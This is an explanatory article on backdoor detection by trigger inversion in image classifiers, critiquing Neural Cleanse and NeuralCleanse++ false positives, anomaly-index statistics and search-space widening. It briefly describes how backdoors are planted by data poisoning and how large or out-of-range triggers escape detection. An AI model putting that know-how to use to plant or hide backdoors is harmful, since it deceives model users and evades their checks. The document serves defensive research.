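# Backdoor trigger reverse-engineering in enlarged search spaces and false positives on clean models

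## How trigger inversion decides that a model has a backdoor

Trigger inversion checks a trained neural network for a backdoor, which causes the network to assign inputs containing a certain pattern to one fixed wrong class while treating all other inputs normally. The person running the check has the trained model and some ordinary inputs, but neither the training data nor the pattern. They therefore use an optimisation algorithm to search for a pattern that would have this effect. If the pattern it finds is unusually small, that counts as a sign that somebody tampered with the model.

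The best-known trigger inversion method is Neural Cleanse, from 2019, and the approach is still in use. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which sums up a US research programme on backdoor detection, reports that trigger inversion achieved acceptable results in more than half of the programme's test rounds. It also reports that the search needs a lot of computation and careful tuning, and works poorly when a trigger looks like a harmless pattern in the data.

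A scan can miss a backdoor. It can also produce a false positive by reporting a planted backdoor in a clean model, meaning one trained normally on unpoisoned data. Understanding where false positives come from requires knowing what the scan measures.

### Backdoors, triggers and ownership watermarks

An image classifier assigns a probability to each class it knows and answers with the most probable one. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed how a dishonest trainer can add a hidden exception to this behaviour. They trained a classifier that recognised US street signs correctly, except that it classified a stop sign with a particular sticker as a speed limit sign. Their main technique was to poison the training data by adding pictures with the sticker and the wrong label, then train as usual. The classifier lost less than 1% in accuracy on clean pictures, so a customer who tested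 it only on held-out clean pictures would not notice the exception.

The sticker is the trigger, the pattern or transformation that activates the backdoor. The target label is the class the model assigns to inputs that carry the trigger. A planted backdoor (many papers say "injected") is one that someone put into a model on purpose.

A backdoor takes little effort to plant. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues picked a target label at random, stamped a white square covering about 1% of the image onto some of the training pictures, and relabelled those pictures as the target. When stamped pictures made up 10 to 20% of the training data, the models assigned the target label to more than 97% of stamped test images in each of four recognition tasks. Accuracy on unstamped images fell by at most 2.62 percentage points.

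Unlike a backdoor trigger, an adversarial example is tailored to one image and doesn't work on others. Universal perturbations fall between the two, since each is a single change that fools an untampered network on many different images. Researchers had already found them when Wang and colleagues proposed their defence. Wang and colleagues mention this work but set it aside because it assumes an uninfected model, while their defence is meant for infected ones. That is a reasonable limit for a paper, but a user of the method doesn't know beforehand whether a model is infected, and may encounter a natural backdoor, which is a trigger that works on a normally trained model although nobody planted it.

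Sometimes a model's owner, rather than an attacker, plants the backdoor. An ownership watermark is a secret behaviour that an owner trains into a model to prove later that the model is theirs. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) builds such a watermark from a backdoor. The owner picks a secret set of inputs, called the trigger set, and assigns each one a wrong label. The owner then trains the model to give those labels, and a verification procedure later checks whether a suspect copy gives them too. The watermark must preserve normal accuracy, and an adversary must not be able to remove it or forge a claim of ownership. Because each input in the trigger set has its own wrong label, this type of watermark need not have a single target label.

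In *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019) describe an earlier watermark design in which an owner-defined pattern, stamped on any input, produces one specific label. Technically, this is the same as a backdoor that makes a model misclassify a stop sign with a sticker on it. They object that existing backdoor defences can remove such a watermark without knowledge of the trigger, and that anyone who discovers the trigger can claim to have put it there. They require a watermark to link verifiably to its owner, survive attempts to remove it, and prevent a rival from adding a second one. Even when trigger inversion correctly detects a backdoor, it doesn't show whether the backdoor is an attack or a watermark.

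### The search for a candidate trigger

Wang and colleagues start from a geometric picture. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each class. In a clean model it takes a large change to move all the pictures of other classes into the region of class A. A planted trigger creates a shortcut into that region. If δ stands for the smallest change that moves every input into the target class t, and |T| for the size of the planted trigger, then

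δ(all → t) ≤ |T|

This inequality holds almost by definition. The planted trigger is itself a change that works, so the smallest change that works cannot be larger. But the inequality alone does not let a scanner infer a planted trigger from a small change. That inference also requires the smallest change to be much larger than |T| for labels that nobody attacked, which is an empirical assumption.

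To measure it, Neural Cleanse describes a candidate trigger by two arrays of numbers. The pattern Δ holds a colour for every pixel, and the mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which determines how strongly the pattern overwrites the original image x. The stamped image is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

pixel by pixel. Take a pixel with brightness 100 and a pattern value of 200. With m = 0 the pixel stays at 100, with m = 1 it becomes 200, and with m = 0.25 it becomes 125. One mask value serves all three colour channels of a pixel, so for a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels the search adjusts 1,024 mask values and 3,072 pattern values. Earlier attacks had used only masks of zeros and ones. Neural Cleanse allows fractions because an optimiser that follows gradients needs quantities it can change a little at a time.

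For a candidate label y, the optimiser then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

over the available clean images. Here f is the classifier and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to y. The loss is about 4.6 when that probability is 1% and about 0.01 when it is 99%, so lowering it means pushing stamped images into class y. The term |m| is the L1 norm of the mask, which is simply the sum of all its values. A mask that fully overwrites a 4 × 4 square has norm 16, and so does one that overwrites 32 pixels at half strength.

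The penalty applies only to the mask, so even extreme colours in Δ don't increase it, provided they stay within the optimiser's allowed range.

The weight λ controls the trade-off between a trigger that works reliably and one that is small. Raising it makes the trigger more compact but may make it fail. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images end up in the candidate class. Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.transformer.poisoning*, the documentation of an open-source implementation, lists default values of 0.001 for the initial λ, 1.5 for the factor by which it changes, and 0.99 for the success threshold. The program can therefore raise λ to shrink the mask while the trigger keeps working, and lower it when the trigger stops working. The documentation also lists 2 as the default norm, whereas the original method uses the L1 norm,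 so two people who both say they ran Neural Cleanse may have penalised different quantities.

The search runs once for every label, treating each in turn as the possible target, so a model with ten classes yields ten candidate triggers and ten mask norms. For a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per label and 5.2 hours in all. They cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping every search early, then finishing only those for the 100 most suspicious labels and another 100 chosen at random.

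This kind of search always returns a mask, because any classifier that can be made to predict a class has some smallest mask for that class, whether or not it has a planted backdoor. Deciding whether a model has a backdoor therefore requires comparing the mask norms across classes.

### From mask norms to a verdict

Neural Cleanse compares them with the median absolute deviation, or MAD. One takes the median of all the norms, then the distance of each norm from that median, and then the median of those distances. Unlike the standard deviation, the MAD barely moves when one or two values are extreme, which is what one wants when looking for an extreme value. In a normal distribution the MAD is about 0.6745 standard deviations, and multiplying it by 1.4826 converts it back into one. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*,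 write the resulting score, the anomaly index, as a single fraction:

anomaly index = |min(L) − med(L)| / (1.4826 · med(|L − med(L)|))

where L is the list of mask norms. Wang and colleagues treat any label with an index above 2 as infected, provided that it lies on the small side of the median. The label that the scanner names in this way is the identified label, which may or may not be the real target.

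Suppose trigger inversion on a model with ten classes gives the norms 20, 60, 64, 66, 70, 72, 74, 76, 80 and 84. The median is 71. The distances from it, in the same order, are 51, 11, 7, 5, 1, 1, 3, 5, 9 and 13, and their median, the MAD, is 6. The robust spread is 6 × 1.4826, or about 8.9. The label with the smallest norm therefore scores 51 / 8.9 = 5.7, far above the threshold, which is the result the method should give when someone has planted a small trigger.

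If the smallest norm were 50 instead of 20, the median and MAD would stay the same, and that label would score 21 / 8.9 = 2.4. Neural Cleanse would still report a backdoor, as it would for any smallest norm below about 53 in this example. But 50 is 70% of the median, and a clean model could easily have one class that is somewhat easier to reach than the rest, perhaps because its images share a simple feature that a small patch can imitate.

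How far below the median a class must fall to count as an outlier depends on how tightly the other classes cluster. With norms of 64, 69, 70, 70, 71, 71, 72, 72, 73 and 74, the median is again 71 but the MAD is only 1. The class at 64 scores 4.7, even though its mask is only 10% smaller than the median. The index measures how unusual a label is compared with the other labels, so a high score doesn't show that the trigger is small in absolute terms.

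Neural Cleanse passes every two-class model as clean. Qiu and colleagues prove that such a model always scores 1 / 1.4826, or about 0.67, because its two norms are equally far from their median.

The more classes a clean model has, the more likely it is that at least one label will be flagged by chance. Wang and colleagues justify the threshold of 2 by a probability of more than 95% that the label is an outlier, and they read an index above 3 as a probability of more than 99.7% that the model is infected. These percentages come from the chance that a single draw from a normal distribution lands within two or three standard deviations of the centre. They are not the probability that somebody planted a backdoor, which also depends on how common backdoors are and how often clean models produce outlier labels. A scan also makes one draw per label. If the norms of a clean model followed a normal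 distribution with known centre and spread, the chance that at least one label fell more than two standard deviations below the centre would be about 21% with 10 labels and 63% with 43.

Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, make this point in general form: with a constant threshold, the probability of a false detection tends to 1 as the number of comparisons grows. Their remedy is a threshold that rises with the number N of comparisons,

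θ = Φ⁻¹((1 − β)^(1/N))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and β is the false positive rate one is willing to accept. They use it for trigger sizes found between pairs of classes, and on the reciprocals of those sizes. Applied to plain norms with one per label and β = 5%, it gives a threshold of 2.57 for 10 labels, 3.04 for 43 and 3.94 for 1,283. The mildly easy class in the example, at 2.4, would then pass, and the planted trigger at 5.7 would not.

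### The first results and two later checks

In the original experiments, Wang and colleagues scanned six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. They had made four of the backdoored models themselves, for handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and two sets of faces (YouTube Face and PubFig). The other two were face recognisers shared by the inventors of a different attack. The scores separated the two groups, with all six backdoored models above 3 and all the clean ones below 2. In each backdoored model, the real target label had a smaller mask norm than any other label.

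| Model | Labels | Norm of planted trigger | Norm of recovered trigger | Uninfected labels also tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 0 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 0 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 23 |
| PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 0 |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 1 |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0 |

(Trojan Watermark owes its name to a trigger that looks like a printed watermark. It has nothing to do with ownership.)

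The recovered triggers are smaller than the planted ones in every row, and for the two Trojan models they also look different and sit in a different part of the image. This is because the objective favours the most compact pattern that works, which need not be the one trained into the model. So even when there was an attacker, a recovered trigger is poor evidence of what they did.

The last column shows the method's first false alarms. On YouTube Face, the scan tagged the real target and 23 uninfected labels; on Trojan Square, it tagged one uninfected label. The faster search on the same YouTube Face model tagged 9 wrong labels instead of 23, while the model's anomaly index hardly changed (3.92 against 3.91). A normal distribution would put about 29 of 1,283 labels below the cut-off, so 23 is not surprising. But chance doesn't fully explain the result, because the clean YouTube Face model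 has just as many labels and its anomaly index stayed below 2. A stricter threshold of 3.94, which the formula gives for 1,283 labels, would have missed the real backdoor because the infected model scored slightly lower.

Wang and colleagues wrote that the extra labels are "not a problematic scenario" in practice, because the scan tags labels that are more vulnerable and users may want the warning. They add that retraining the model to ignore the recovered triggers also repairs these labels and lowers accuracy by less than 1%. This reasoning is sound if the user wants to know where the model is weak, but it does not help a user who wants to know whether a supplier planted a backdoor, because the scan produces the same kind of output for a weak class in a clean model as for a planted one.

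The 2019 evidence on whole models is weaker than it appears. The two Trojan models are identical before infection, so only five different clean models were tested. Finding no false positives among five models is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false-positive rate as high as 45%.

Later tests found clean models that Neural Cleanse flagged as backdoored. Qiu and colleagues trained four deep architectures on each of two datasets, once cleanly and once with a backdoor whose trigger covered 3.5% of the image. Neural Cleanse distinguished the clean version from the backdoored one in one of the eight cases. It flagged both versions of VGG19 and ResNet101 on the traffic signs and passed both versions in the other five cases. The deeper the network, the more the recovered pattern resembled images of the target class instead of the trigger. In a 2023 comparison, Xiang and colleagues ran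 Neural Cleanse at a setting meant to produce 5% false positives. It cleared 90% of the clean models for traffic signs and for Imagenette (a small subset of the ImageNet photographs), but only 60% of those for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The CIFAR-10 estimate is rough because it comes from ten models, but four false positives out of ten would be unlikely if the true rate were 5%.

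### The search space and its four dimensions

All these results come from one particular search. The search space is the set of triggers that the optimiser may consider, and it has four dimensions: the pixel values a trigger may contain, its size, the kind of transformation it performs, and the classes between which it must work. Other methods set these dimensions differently from Neural Cleanse.

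Pixel values normally stay within the range an image file can hold, such as 0 to 255. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, enforce this by clipping, which sets any pixel value that the optimiser pushes out of range to the nearest valid value. The stamping formula does not require this limit, and Li and colleagues removed it when they scanned their own watermarked models.

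Neural Cleanse lets the mask cover the whole image and restrains its size only through the penalty λ·|m|. However, it flags a trigger as suspicious only when the trigger is much smaller than those of the other labels, so large triggers can escape detection. Wang and colleagues tested this on traffic signs by enlarging the planted square from 4 × 4 pixels to 16 × 16, a quarter of the image. Beyond 14 × 14, the recovered trigger's norm could not be distinguished from those of the uninfected labels, and the anomaly index fell below the threshold. They could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image on YouTube Face but only 18% on MNIST. A defender who wants to catch larger triggers has to treat larger masks as suspicious, but uninfected labels also produce masks of that size.

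Trigger searches differ in the operation they assume turns a clean image into a triggered one. Neural Cleanse overwrites pixels at the same place in every image. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis instead add a faint pattern v to the whole image, x′ = x + v with clipping, and measure the size of v rather than of a mask. They also show that a generalised version of their detector can handle patterns that multiply pixel values. When the attacker's operation is unknown, a scanner can run several searches. *UMD* runs one for overwriting and one for adding, and reports an attack if either search detects one. This catches more kinds of backdoor but gives a clean model two chances to be wrongly flagged. If each search had a 5% false positive rate and their errors were independent, the combined rate would be nearly 10%.

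The remaining dimension of the search is the choice of source and target classes. The standard form of Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger that moves images of all other classes into the candidate class. It may miss a narrower trigger, which an attacker can plant to turn only stop signs into speed limit signs, for example. Wang and colleagues propose a variant that searches each pair of source and target classes separately, and Xiang, Miller and Kesidis build their whole method on such pairs. K classes give K(K − 1) pairs, which is 90 for ten classes and 1,806 for the 43 traffic sign classes.

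A trigger for one pair of classes can be smaller than a trigger for all classes at once, and some pairs are already easily confused. If a classifier mistakes many cats for dogs, a small perturbation will make it misclassify most of the other cats too. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis correct for this source of false detections by estimating the perturbation size equivalent to the existing confusion and adding it to the measured size. They also compute the probability that the most extreme of all K(K − 1) values would arise by chance, which accounts for the number of comparisons.

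A control experiment in *UMD* shows what happens without such care. Xiang, Xiong and Li searched for a small additive pattern for every class pair and applied a MAD-based outlier test directly to the pattern sizes, again with a nominal false positive rate of 5%. This simplified detector flagged all 40 backdoored CIFAR-10 models in the test, but also all ten clean ones.

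## An experiment that widened the pixel range on clean and watermarked models

Li and colleagues built an ownership watermark from pixel values that no image can contain. To test whether trigger inversion could find it once the search allowed such values, they scanned 60 watermarked and 60 clean models with NeuralCleanse++, their modified version of Neural Cleanse. The scan flagged 6 of the watermarked models and 11 of the clean ones. They believe that the larger search space contains natural backdoors and that the scan found some of these instead of the watermark. That may be true, but these results are weak evidence for it.

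### A watermark made of impossible pixel values

The models take inputs normalised to between 0 and 1, where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. The watermark is a block of 6 × 6 pixels, each set to either +2000 or −2000. For WISDM, a set of motion-sensor readings used to recognise physical activities, the block is 3 × 3. A 6 × 6 block allows 2³⁶ patterns, or about 69 billion, while a 3 × 3 block allows 512.

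To link a watermark to its owner, the design has the owner sign a short text with a private cryptographic key. A hash function then turns the signature into a pattern, a position in the image and a target label. Anyone with the owner's public key can check the signature and recompute the pattern. Finding a signature that would produce a pattern already in somebody else's model is computationally infeasible.

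Training then teaches the model two behaviours. If W is the block and −W is the same block with every sign reversed, the model should satisfy

f(x with W) = the correct label of x

f(x with −W) = t

for every input x, where t is the target label. The first condition is the null embedding. A picture of a cat with W stamped on it must still count as a cat, and a picture of a lorry as a lorry. The second condition is the true embedding, under which both pictures must receive the label t once they carry −W. To verify a watermark, one stamps both blocks onto test inputs and checks that the model gives the required answers at least 80% of the time.

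The true embedding is an ordinary planted backdoor with an unusual trigger. The null embedding is new and is meant to keep a rival from adding a second watermark. A model can learn to ignore one particular combination of enormous numbers during its initial training, but Li and colleagues found that it cannot learn to do so afterwards without losing its accuracy on ordinary inputs. In an earlier version of their paper, which covers four tasks, they tried to train random pirate watermarks into finished models. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from 98.7% to 19.0% for handwritten digits and from 85.8% to 17.8% for photographs of objects, and the original watermark stopped working too. By contrast, adding the owner's watermark during initial training lowered ordinary accuracy by an average of 0.93% across the four tasks.

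### Why ordinary Neural Cleanse misses it

The watermark's true embedding falls outside the standard search space in only one of its four dimensions, the pixel values. Like the triggers Neural Cleanse looks for, it overwrites pixels at a fixed place, works on inputs of every class and has a single target label. It is also small. The block covers 3.5% of a 32 × 32 pixel image, far less than the 14 × 14 square at which Neural Cleanse began to miss planted triggers on traffic signs.

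The earlier version of the paper gives the anomaly index that ordinary Neural Cleanse produced on each of the four tasks:

| Task | Clean model | Watermarked model |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.88 | 1.32 |
| Faces | 2.05 | 1.85 |
| Traffic signs | 2.72 | 1.85 |
| Objects | 1.12 | 0.99 |

All four watermarked models stay below the threshold of 2, so the scan does not flag them. Li and colleagues argue that this is because Neural Cleanse assumes a backdoor is a small change to the input, whereas values of ±2000 are a very large one. They measure the size of a change by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing 36 pixels by 2000 in each of three colour channels gives an L2 norm of about 20,800, while turning an entirely black 32 × 32 image white gives only 55.

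This explanation does not quite fit Neural Cleanse, which penalises only the mask and so gives the block a norm of 36 whatever its pixel values. The explanation would suit a method that penalises the change itself, such as Xiang, Miller and Kesidis's search for faint additive patterns. Neural Cleanse misses the watermark because it limits pattern values to at most 1, and the model has learned to respond to −W, not to a black-and-white block of the same shape.

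### How NeuralCleanse++ widens the search

An adversary who knows how the watermark works can remove this obstacle. NeuralCleanse++ lets pattern values range from −2000 to 2000, an interval 4,000 times as wide as the normal one. The stamping formula stays the same. With a mask value of 1 and a pattern value of −2000, a pixel at 0.4 becomes −2000, so the optimiser can now build the block −W exactly. (It can also change a pixel by the whole normal range with a mask value of only 0.0005, which makes the size of a mask much less informative.)

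Li and colleagues ran both versions of the scan on six tasks, with ten clean and ten watermarked models for each. Under the normal range, the anomaly index of the clean models averaged about 1.67 over all tasks, and on several tasks it was about 2. Under the wide range the overall average was about 1.73. The flagged models numbered as follows:

| Models scanned with the wide range | Flagged | Share | 95% confidence interval |
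|---|---|---|---|
| 60 watermarked | 6 | 10% | 4% to 21% |
| 60 clean | 11 | 18% | 10% to 30% |

Every watermarked model contains a trigger that works on almost all inputs and lies inside the widened search space, so a perfect search would have found one in all 60 models. NeuralCleanse++ did not flag 54 of them, and it identified the wrong labels in the six it did flag. A flag from NeuralCleanse++ therefore doesn't indicate that a model carries this watermark. Taken at face value, the counts make a flag slightly more likely to come from a clean model.

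Including a trigger in the search space evidently doesn't mean that the optimiser will reach it. The optimiser moves in whatever direction lowers the loss, so the loss has to fall as it approaches the trigger, even from far away. With this watermark, the loss may fall very little at that distance. In the earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues checked 1,000 random watermarks against models that carried a different one. None passed verification on digits, faces or traffic signs, and on objects only 0.1% did. A random block matches the real one on about half its positive and negative signs, so a partial match does not seem to produce a partial response, though a pass-or-fail check would miss a weak one. The optimiser may also settle on a different pattern of extreme values that pushes inputs into a class using a smaller mask.

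### What the counts say about natural backdoors

Li and colleagues claim that the triggers in the clean models are natural backdoors, and that they were found because the search space was larger.

The first claim is in one sense almost true by definition, because nobody planted anything in the clean models, so any trigger that meets the search's 99% success standard in one of them is a natural backdoor. But the same is true of the triggers for all the labels that the scan did not flag, and of the triggers that ordinary Neural Cleanse recovers from clean models. Showing that the flagged triggers are special would require examining their absolute size, whether they work on images that the search did not use, and whether a second run from a different starting point finds them again. Li and colleagues show none of the recovered triggers.

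Comparing 6 with 11 doesn't test the second claim, because both numbers come from the wide range. Their difference can only show whether watermarked and clean models behave differently under that range, not what effect widening had.

The difference is also well within chance. If watermarking had no effect and the 17 flagged models fell at random into the two groups of 60, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 11 would occur about 30% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p = 0.30). This calculation pools all six tasks, although some may produce more false alarms than others. Pooling matters little here, because even if all 17 had come from just two tasks, making the comparison 6 of 20 against 11 of 20, p would still be 0.20.

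With so few models, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The data are compatible with clean models being flagged anywhere from 4 percentage points less often to 21 points more often than watermarked ones. If the true rates were 10% and 18%, an experiment would need roughly 270 models of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

What the second claim requires is a comparison of clean models under the normal range with clean models under the wide one. Li and colleagues give the average index for both ranges but count the flagged clean models only for the wide one. If the normal range had also flagged 11 of the 60, widening it would have changed nothing. Treating the two scans as separate samples, the normal range would have had to flag no more than three clean models for the increase to 11 to be statistically significant. (A test that paired the two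 scans of each model could pick up a smaller change, but it would need the individual scores.)

A count as low as three looks unlikely. Li and colleagues report averages of about 2 across ten models on several tasks. Since the threshold is also 2, some of those models must score above it unless all ten score just below it. In the earlier version of the paper, two of the four scores for clean models, 2.05 and 2.72, exceed the threshold under the normal range, while none of the scores for watermarked models do. So clean models raised more alarms than watermarked ones even without the wider range, and this is the pattern that the natural-backdoor explanation is supposed to account for. Four scores of each kind are too few to prove it, but they suggest that the pixel range is not the cause.

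A false alarm rate of 18% (11 in 60 scans) is also not high for Neural Cleanse. Chance alone would produce 21% for ten-class models with normally distributed mask norms, and Qiu and colleagues found two in eight, though that comparison is rough because their networks were different and much deeper. The explanations for false alarms in the normal pixel range are therefore enough to account for these 11.

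The average index barely moved either, from about 1.67 to about 1.73. This gives no reason to think that widening made false alarms more common, but it doesn't rule that out, because an average can stay still while more models rise above the threshold and others fall. The index is also relative, so it would not move if extreme values allowed the optimiser to shrink the masks of all labels by the same factor. The model would then have a much smaller trigger for every class, so a steady index is compatible with many new natural backdoors as well as with none.

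A simple way to separate the possibilities would be to take a trigger that NeuralCleanse++ recovered from a clean model, clip its values to between 0 and 1, and stamp it on fresh images. If the clipped trigger still works, the ordinary search could have found it without the wider range. If it fails, and no equally small trigger exists within the normal range, the model has a natural backdoor that exists only in the larger search space.

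### Whether watermark training makes models steadier

If a larger experiment confirmed that clean models set off more alarms than watermarked ones under the wide range, something about watermark training would have to make natural backdoor triggers rarer or harder to find. Natural backdoors in the larger space alone would not explain the gap, because the search covers the same space for both kinds of model.

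The null embedding suggests a possible explanation. A watermarked model is trained throughout on images with pixels at ±2000 and learns to classify them correctly anyway, whereas a clean model is never trained on values above 1, so its training doesn't constrain its behavior at 2000. If learning to ignore one extreme block carried over to others, extreme values in general would have less effect on a watermarked model's predictions, and the search would find fewer classes that are unusually easy to trigger. Li and colleagues did not test this.

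Altınay, İşler and Erkin (2025) later reimplemented the watermark, without the true embedding, in *Extending Null Embedding for Deep Neural Network (DNN) Watermarking*. They trained five models for each setting on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. To watermark a model, they added stamped copies of 10% of the training images, with their correct labels, to its training data. When they stamped the 6 × 6 block used in training onto CIFAR-10 images, the watermarked models still classified 97% of them correctly, while clean models classified only 12% correctly, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

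The clean models were also extremely confident in their wrong answers. Their average loss on stamped images was about 74, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 10⁻³² for the correct class, against a loss of 0.11 for the watermarked models. An accuracy near 10% could mean that the block sent every image to a single class, which would make it a natural backdoor covering 3.5% of the picture, or that it scattered images over all ten classes. Altınay and colleagues do not report which classes the models chose, and they ran no trigger inversion, so their work does not replicate the NeuralCleanse++ result.

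The contrast nearly disappears on MNIST, where clean models correctly classified 95% of the stamped digits without ever having seen the block, compared with 99.6% for watermarked models. If watermarked models avoid being flagged because they are steady under extreme values, that steadiness should therefore make a large difference on CIFAR-10 and very little on MNIST. The MNIST result also shows why the original design includes a true embedding, which requires the inverse block to force one particular wrong label. Altınay and colleagues consider this unnecessary and suggest accepting a watermark on MNIST when accuracy on stamped digits reaches 99%. But the standard deviation among clean models was 4.4 points, so a clean model only one standard deviation above the average would pass as watermarked. A clean model is much less likely to also meet the true embedding's requirement.

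The steadiness doesn't seem to extend far beyond the trained block. In their piracy experiment, Li and colleagues measured how their watermarked models responded to a pirate's block before the pirate had done any training. With such a block on the image, the models classified 10.2% of digits correctly, 10.8% of objects, 7.6% of traffic signs and 1.1% of faces. With their own block, the same models scored between 83.6% and 98.5%. The 10.8% for objects is about as bad as the 12% that Altınay and colleagues measured for clean CIFAR-10 models. A watermarked model has learned to tolerate one pattern of extreme values at one position, but other such patterns disrupt it as much as they disrupt a clean model.

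How well the models learned to ignore extreme pixels also depended on where the pixels were. When Altınay and colleagues scattered the 36 extreme pixels at random over the image instead of keeping them in a block, the CIFAR-10 models classified only 66% of stamped images correctly, even though they had trained on that same pattern. With a pattern along the top and left edges, accuracy was 99.5%. This is another reason to doubt that learning to ignore extreme values makes a model robust in general.

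These figures count against the idea that watermark training protects a model from extreme values in general, but they don't rule out a narrower effect. The NeuralCleanse++ optimiser builds up a pattern gradually, through partial masks and intermediate values, rather than stamping a complete block of ±2000, and watermarked models might be more stable during that process. The two sets of measurements also come from different implementations. They disagree on digits, where the clean models in the later work handled an extreme block well but the watermarked models in the earlier work did not handle a foreign one. Scaling may partly explain this, because values of ±2000 are far more extreme on inputs between 0 and 1 than on inputs between 0 and 255, the range to which Altınay and colleagues compare them.

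Whatever caused the 11 alarms, a trigger that depends on values outside the normal range poses little danger to a system that accepts ordinary image files, because their pixel values cannot exceed 1 after normalisation. An attacker, or an owner who wants to verify this watermark, must be able to pass arbitrary numbers directly to the model, and clipping the inputs would stop both.

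## What the mathematics predicts when the search space grows

The scans by Li and colleagues do not show whether a wider search should produce more false positives. Part of the answer follows from the definition of the search.

### Every label's smallest trigger shrinks

Let n(y, S) be the smallest mask norm with which a trigger in the search space S can move the clean images into label y. If a larger space S′ contains all of S, then

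n(y, S′) ≤ n(y, S) for every label y,

because the best trigger in S is still available in S′. This holds for any classifier, and for wider pixel ranges, larger triggers and extra transformations alike, as long as one measure of size covers them all. It concerns the true minimum, though. An optimiser that stops early can return a larger mask from the larger space, simply because it had more to search.

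Widening the search space therefore makes every label easier to reach, whether or not it was attacked. But the anomaly index is relative, so it stays the same if all the trigger norms halve or all fall by 5. A planted label stands out more only if the gap between its norm and the others grows relative to their spread.

If a planted trigger already lies in the narrow space, widening the space may barely lower the planted label's norm, since the narrow search could already use that trigger. In the earlier example of ten norms, the planted label had a norm of 20, the others had norms from 60 to 84, and the index was 5.7. If a wider space lowers each of the other nine norms by 40 and leaves the planted label's at 20, the index drops to 1.2 and the scanner passes a backdoored model.

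If widening the search space brings a previously excluded planted trigger within reach, the target label's norm can be no larger than the trigger's size |T|. This helps detection only if the other labels' norms in the wide space are still much larger than |T|. The target label's norm may also be well below |T|, because *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) shows that many patterns that look nothing like the planted trigger can produce the same label.

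Widening the search space produces a false positive on a clean model when one label's minimum happens to fall much further than the others'. The inequality allows this but doesn't imply that it is likely.

### A linear example with extreme pixel values

Suppose every pixel starts at 0, and raising any pixel by 1 raises a label's score by 0.5. Three labels need their scores to rise by 6, 5 and 4 before the classifier picks them. A mask value m and a pattern value Δ turn a pixel of 0 into m·Δ, which adds 0.5·m·Δ to the score. If V is the largest pattern value allowed, the smallest mask norm that works is

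required rise / (0.5 · V)

| Label | Required rise | Norm with values up to 1 | Norm with values up to 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 12 | 0.006 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 0.005 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 0.004 |

With values up to 1, the trigger for label A has to overwrite twelve pixels completely. With values up to 2000, one pixel with a mask value of 0.006 has the same effect, because 0.006 × 2000 = 12. Every norm is 2,000 times smaller, so the ratios between them don't change and the anomaly index stays at 0.67.

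Now suppose somebody has also planted a block of 36 pixels at extreme values that forces label A. The block has a mask norm of 36, but the wide search can reach label A without it at a norm of 0.006. Because the block's norm is 6,000 times as large, even a perfect optimiser would not return it. These figures illustrate the formula and are not measurements, and real networks are not linear.

Part of the argument still applies to real networks. When m is tiny, the stamping formula leaves the original pixel almost intact and adds m·Δ to it. A wider pixel range therefore also allows a different kind of transformation, in which a faint mask with extreme pattern values adds a pattern to the image instead of overwriting it. With pattern values of 2000, a mask norm of only about 0.5 is enough to add 1 to every pixel of a 32 × 32 image, which is the full range from black to white. The 36-pixel block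 is the lowest-norm trigger for its label only if every additive pattern with an average strength below about 70 per pixel fails (36 × 2000 / 1,024 ≈ 70). The network would have to be remarkably stable for that to hold on images whose pixels lie between 0 and 1. Additive patterns may therefore be why NeuralCleanse++ identified the wrong labels. If so, the masks it recovered should have norms far below 36.

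Even a linear model can produce a false positive in the larger search space if its weights are uneven. A mask value cannot exceed 1, so a narrow search has to spread its trigger over many pixels. With trigger values up to 2000, changing the single most responsive pixel is enough. Suppose nine labels have a weight of 0.5 at every pixel, and their scores must rise by 4.2, 4.4 and so on up to 5.8. A tenth label's score must rise by 5, and its weight is 2 at one pixel and 0.4 at all others. With trigger values up to 1, the nine labels need mask norms from 8.4 to 11.6 and the tenth needs 8.5, so the tenth does not stand out and its anomaly index is 0.9. With values up to 2000, the nine need norms from 0.0042 to 0.0058 and the tenth needs 0.00125. Its index rises to 4.9, and the scanner falsely reports a backdoor.

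The natural backdoors that Li and colleagues suspect are therefore possible even in the simplest classifier. Only experiments can show whether real networks have them, and the average scores give little sign of them. Widening the search space changed the clean models' mean index by no more than 0.2 on any of the six tasks, while individual models on most tasks differed from one another by 0.5 or more.

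### Each label is another chance of a false alarm

The false alarm rates given earlier, 21% for 10 labels and 63% for 43, follow from the 2.3% chance that a single normal draw falls more than two standard deviations below the centre. If the norms are independent, the chance that at least one of N labels does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0228)^N

Widening the pixel range or enlarging the trigger doesn't change N, so the false positive rate predicted by this calculation stays the same. The rate could change only if the shape of the distribution changed.

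A real scanner must also estimate the centre and spread from the same few norms. With ten labels, the estimated spread is sometimes too small by chance, which inflates the index. The actual rate for ten normally distributed norms is therefore somewhat above 21%.

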